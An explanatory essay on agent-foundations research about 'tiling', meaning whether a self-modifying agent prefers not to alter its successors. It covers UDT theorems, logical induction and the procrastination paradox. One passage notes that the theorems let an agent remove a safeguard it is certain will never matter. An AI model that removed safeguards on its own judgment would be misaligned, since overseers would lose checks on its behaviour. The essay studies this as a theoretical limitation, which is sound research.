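Demski and colleagues define tiling in terms of trust, without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times, in which case a design tiles if the earlier agent would not prefer to modify the later one. Whether one agent trusts another depends on which modifications are available.

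Not every maximizer passes this test. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45. But after heads, an agent that updates its probabilities refuses, because paying would only lose it $10. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays.

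Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this reason to change. A UDT agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, so it pays after heads without first rewriting itself. Dai proposed two versions, UDT 1.1, in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once, with an action for every observation it might make, and UDT 1.0, in which it waits for an observation and then chooses only its response to that one.

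In Demski and colleagues' model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a certain way to some other observation. Each self-modifying action has a harmless twin that looks the same from outside. For example, the twin of altering a circuit with a soldering iron is pretending to alter it. One can therefore describe the *effective* behavior of any policy by replacing each modification with its twin and writing the forced responses into the policy.

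The first theorem, about UDT 1.1, assumes *policy fairness*, which means that utility depends only on effective behavior. In a fair environment, an agent may lose utility for walking east, but not for being written in Python. Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because a policy with the same effective behavior and no modification has the same utility.

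The paper describes this as unsatisfying because the agent decides in advance, in one enormous calculation, what it will do in every circumstance, so it has no later self to trust. The Vingean principle was meant to avoid the need to work out every action in advance.

UDT 1.0 leaves its later choices open, which exposes it to a new problem. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice. It always knows which press it is making, but at the second it can't remember the first. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it will choose red the other time, red is worth $4 and green is worth $2, so it presses red. It may press red the other time for the same reason. Such an agent would want to rewire itself, because it could be sure of $10 by pressing green the first time and forcing itself to press green the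 second time.

The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming *policy coordination*. If some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, the agent must also judge each of that policy's actions at least as good as its own. With policy fairness, this implies that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did. A policy with the same effective behavior but no self-modification would be equally good overall, so the agent would have to judge that policy's action at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues call policy coordination "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", because the agent trusts itself only on the premise that its decisions are good.

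### A proof that relies on the decision procedure

Their third theorem comes closer to what the Vingean principle requires. The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later but need not know which action it will take. The theorem relies on five assumptions, and a river example (a reconstruction) illustrates the role of each.

At dawn, the agent can solder a wire that will force it to send the ferry when it reads the gauge at noon. Or it can do something ordinary, such as sending word to the boatman, and choose at noon in the usual way. *Limited self-modification* is the assumption that each modification forces the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that this response isn't itself a modification. Suppose the expected utility is 0.62 for soldering the wire and 0.71 for the best combination of an ordinary action at dawn and an action at noon.

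| Step in the argument | What justifies it |
|---|---|
| Soldering the wire is worth as much as pretending to solder it and then sending the ferry anyway, namely 0.62 | Fine-grained fairness |
| The best combination is worth at least that much, and here it is worth 0.71 | The meaning of "best", since pretending to solder is an ordinary action |
| Some ordinary action at dawn is worth at least 0.71 if the agent then does "whatever the best combination prescribes at noon" | Faith in joint argmax |
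| The noon action in the best combination is also the one the agent will judge best when it considers noon alone | Action coordination |
| The agent already knows that it will take the noon action it judges best, so the condition in the third step adds nothing | Knowledge of the decision procedure |

The agent therefore values that ordinary action at 0.71 or more and has no reason to solder the wire. The same reasoning applies to any other modification, because none can be worth more than the best combination.

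The result depends mostly on an assumption called *faith in joint argmax*, where *argmax* is the mathematical name for the option at which a quantity is highest. The agent must value "whatever the best combination prescribes" as highly as if it knew that the best combination ends with the boatman, but it doesn't have to know this. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they concede that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. The proof-based maximizer was stopped because it didn't know how well its successor would do, whereas an agent with faith in joint argmax has the right figure by assumption.

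The authors also call their limits on self-modification severe. They expect a better theorem could relax these limits considerably, but not entirely for agents that learn. If a modification changes an agent permanently, the agent never sees all the consequences, so it can't fully learn from experience whether the modification was good.

In this model, a modification can only commit the agent to a response in advance. It can't make the agent think faster or notice more, which is the usual reason for a limited agent to improve itself. The theorems therefore explain why an agent that already chooses well by its own standards would not modify itself, but they don't cover an agent that builds a smarter successor because it can't find the best action itself.

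### Why the results are hard to compare

The theorems about UDT concern whether an agent would prefer to modify itself, while the finding about proof-based maximizers concerns whether a parent could prove a successor acceptable. A design can pass either test and fail the other, so the results don't contradict each other. The theorems do support the view that maximizing alone doesn't cause the failure, because UDT agents maximize and don't prefer to modify themselves.

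Under the new test, satisficers lose the advantage they had over maximizers when both had to prove things. A satisficer whose present design already reaches its level has no reason to prefer another, so it usually passes. But Sally, who wanted 9 expected paperclips and would get only 8.5, fails. UDT agents pass under the assumptions above.

Passing the new test also guarantees less about results. A fallback agent that approves a successor has proved that the handover is at least as good as its fallback. An agent that doesn't want to modify itself has only compared two estimates, and both may be far too high, so an agent with bad judgment may see no reason to change it.

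An agent that has no preference for changing itself can be indifferent between changing and staying the same. Under the fairness assumptions, if the agent would have sent the ferry anyway, soldering the wire is exactly as good as leaving it alone, so the agent may do either. Similarly, if an agent is certain that a safeguard will never affect what happens, removing it doesn't change expected utility, and the theorems allow the agent to remove it.

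### When the agent's faith is only approximately right

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the main assumption by allowing the agent to undervalue its own later choice by up to some amount ε. The conclusion weakens by the same amount, so no self-modifying action looks better than the best ordinary action by more than ε.

Suppose the river agent values "whatever the best combination prescribes" at 0.69 instead of 0.71. Then ε is 0.02, and a modification worth 0.71 could look at most 0.02 better than leaving the design alone. The error doesn't grow, because the proof uses the assumption only once and no later step multiplies it. If the agent also makes mistakes about coordination or about its own decision procedure, bounds on the effects of those mistakes are added to ε. But to cover every modification, ε must be as large as the worst error for any relevant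 pair of observations.

An agent that learns can reduce the error. The note uses a model by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) in which an agent tests hypotheses that each recommend an action and predict its reward, and stops following those whose rewards fall short of the prediction. Under suitable conditions, the *average* error over all rounds approaches zero. If the best combination also beats the rest by some fixed amount, the fraction of rounds in which the agent chooses a different one approaches zero too.

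An agent can keep making errors forever even as its average error approaches zero. Suppose it makes an error of 0.5 in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on. After a million rounds it has made seven errors, and its average error is 0.0000035. That would be excellent for an agent that plays the same game repeatedly, but it is less reassuring for one that may rewrite itself, because a single mistaken rewrite could be permanent.

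The first version of the result also assumes that what the agent does now is independent, by its own estimate, of what it will do on other occasions. Without this assumption, an agent can reject an action that is better whatever happens later. In the note's example, the agent chooses between two actions now, A and B, and between X and Y later:

| | If it later does X | If it later does Y |
|---|---|---|
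| A now | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B now | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better in both columns. But if the agent believes it would follow A with Y and B with X, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, so it chooses B. It would then have a reason to modify itself, because doing A and forcing itself to do X would be worth 0.9.

The note offers two ways to manage without independence. One is to consider only situations in which the agent's current action is at least as good as its alternatives, whatever the agent does later. The agent then approves of itself in those situations, but the best policy may lie outside them. The other is for the agent to commit to trying every combination repeatedly, but less and less often. It can do this without irreversible self-modification, because it can take the harmless twin and then carry out the forced response by choice.

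That kind of exploration suits an agent whose mistakes do little harm. "Every combination" would include burning the ferry if that were among the river agent's actions, and an agent that acts only once can't explore at all. Both approaches keep the limit of one forced response per modification, and they assume that the modified agent uses the same system of probabilities as the original. The note acknowledges that a successor with its own way of estimating would need a new argument. A self-improving agent would most want to build that kind of successor.

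### Trust among logical inductors

Demski and colleagues would start from *logical induction* to replace these assumptions with a realistic account of limited reasoning. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements while the reasoner is still working out which are true. It resembles a market in which traders buy and sell bets on statements, and the price of a bet is the statement's probability. The classical standard of rationality requires that nobody could offer you a set of bets on which you are certain to lose. A limited reasoner can't meet that standard, because anyone with more computing time knows things that it doesn't. A *logical inductor* has to meet only a weaker standard, which is that no trader that runs in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

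If no efficient method predicts certain far-off digits of π, the market learns to price "this digit is a 7" at about 10 per cent. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possibilities come to add up to 1, even before the market can identify the right one. A logical inductor's current estimate of a quantity also comes to match its current estimate of what its later estimate will be. This is a kind of trust in its own future reasoning that a consistent theory can't have in its own proofs.

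A restricted tiling result builds on this last property. An agent chooses between two actions at every step, forever. It compares continuing to choose for itself with letting another program choose the next *k* actions before the agent resumes choosing. In the limit, the agent expects to gain nothing by letting the other program choose.

The proof is by induction on *k*. The agent considers how it will judge the last of these choices when it gets there, concludes that it would do at least as well as the other program, and works back one step at a time. The proof needs one substantial assumption, which resembles faith in joint argmax. The agent must expect the same utility from "the action I will choose" as from the specific action it judges best, even after something else has chosen for it for up to *k* steps.

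The result applies only under narrow conditions:

- The rival program has to choose its actions without looking at the surroundings or at the inductor's own probabilities. The agent can then work out what the rival will do, which again leaves out the case that the Vingean principle is about.
- Utility depends only on the actions taken. An environment that contains a predictor, such as the one that pays $100 after tails, doesn't fit this description.
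- The agent has to remember its past actions. If it expects to forget some of them, its later judgment no longer reflects everything it knows now, and the step back from later judgment to present choice can fail.
- The number *k* has to stay fixed. A longer stretch requires more of the agent's estimates to be accurate at the same time, and if the stretch keeps growing, there may never be a moment when all of them are.

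The last condition has a human counterpart. A swimmer may be sure that anyone who keeps swimming will reach a distant island, but stay on the beach because they doubt they will keep swimming the whole way.

Combining logical induction with UDT raises another difficulty. An updateless agent acts on its initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's initial beliefs can be almost anything because it has not yet had time to compute. Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts on what it has since worked out unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a version of the predictor's game in which the coin is biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the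 practice tosses that might have occurred, the agent should ignore them. Demski and colleagues sketch conditions that might lead an agent to make the same distinction for mathematical knowledge, and conjecture that a tiling theorem would follow.

### Procrastination without proofs

Fallenstein and Soares expected self-reference to cause trouble even for agents that never prove anything. Their evidence was that an agent using Christiano's system of probabilities can put off pressing a button forever, in almost the same way as a proof-based agent. Fallenstein gave the argument in a short technical report, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, which MIRI released alongside their paper.

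*reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a simpler version of the argument. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the oracle. In this version, an endless line of agents all want someone to press the button. Each agent must press it if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will. Otherwise, the agent may either press it or not.

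Suppose the probability that some agent from the tenth onward presses the button were below 1. Then the probability that some agent from the eleventh onward presses it would also be below 1, so the tenth agent would have to press it. That would make the first probability 1, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so the oracle must always give probability 1 to a later agent pressing the button. But then no agent is obliged to press it, and the oracle's answers remain consistent even if none ever does.

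These agents maximize expected utility without using proofs. They would also pass the test of not preferring to modify themselves, since each is already certain that the button will be pressed and no modification could look better. An agent can therefore prefer no change to its design at every step and still never achieve anything.

This problem may also affect Demski and colleagues' third theorem. Its proof requires an agent to form expectations about its own expectations, and they suggest making this rigorous with Christiano's framework, where Fallenstein found procrastination. One possible remedy is to require that sufficiently late actions have little effect on utility, as they do under discounting. The tiling result for logical inductors already assumes this.

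The paradox supports the broader claim that an agent can trust its successors too much, whether it relies on proofs or on probabilities. It does not bring back the proof-based maximizer's particular difficulty, which was showing that no other action is better.

### Whether the work on proofs still matters

Fallenstein and Soares also expected self-improving agents to keep using formal logic whenever they wanted very high confidence in some property of a successor's code. Unlike the Gödel machine, an agent that estimates can use proofs without relying on them completely. For example, it could give the consistency of ZFC a probability of 0.9999 and treat a successor's proof in ZFC as very strong evidence.

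Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach. Results based on probabilities look strong enough to Demski, and their solutions look less suspicious than the logical devices that get around Löb's theorem. Demski also thinks expected utility better describes how agents behave. Demski would rather prove that a system as a whole has certain safety properties, and that these properties tile, than require a proof that every action is safe. Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to help explain how agents cooperate.

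These reasons make a persuasive case for the research direction, but the first depends on results that mostly have not been obtained yet. The existing theorems assume either that the agent knows how good its later choices will be or that it can learn this by repeated trial.

Others have doubted from the beginning that the subject is relevant. Some pointed out that people predict their own behavior well enough despite Löb's theorem, and that programmers routinely prove facts about programs. Another reader replied that the tools programmers use are not fully general and never assert their own soundness, so Löb's theorem isn't a problem for them. People do have some confidence in their own reasoning, but nobody understands that confidence well enough to program it.

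A critic in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* argued that there were so many possible models of self-improving AI that work on any one of them was unlikely to matter. The critic said one could as easily model such a system on the Chinese economy or on a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions. Yudkowsky answered that a model can be useful without being realistic. A program that would play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is very different from Deep Blue, but someone who couldn't describe even that program would be confused about chess. Yudkowsky counted the work on proofs as progress by the same standard, because it had made it possible to state what was missing for agents that use probabilities.

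More recently, someone asked Demski whether keeping part of an AI's learning algorithm fixed might remove much of the problem, since the system would never fully rewrite itself. Demski was pessimistic, because if nobody understands the algorithm a system has learned, it is hard to rule out that the system contains other agents with their own views about whether to improve themselves.
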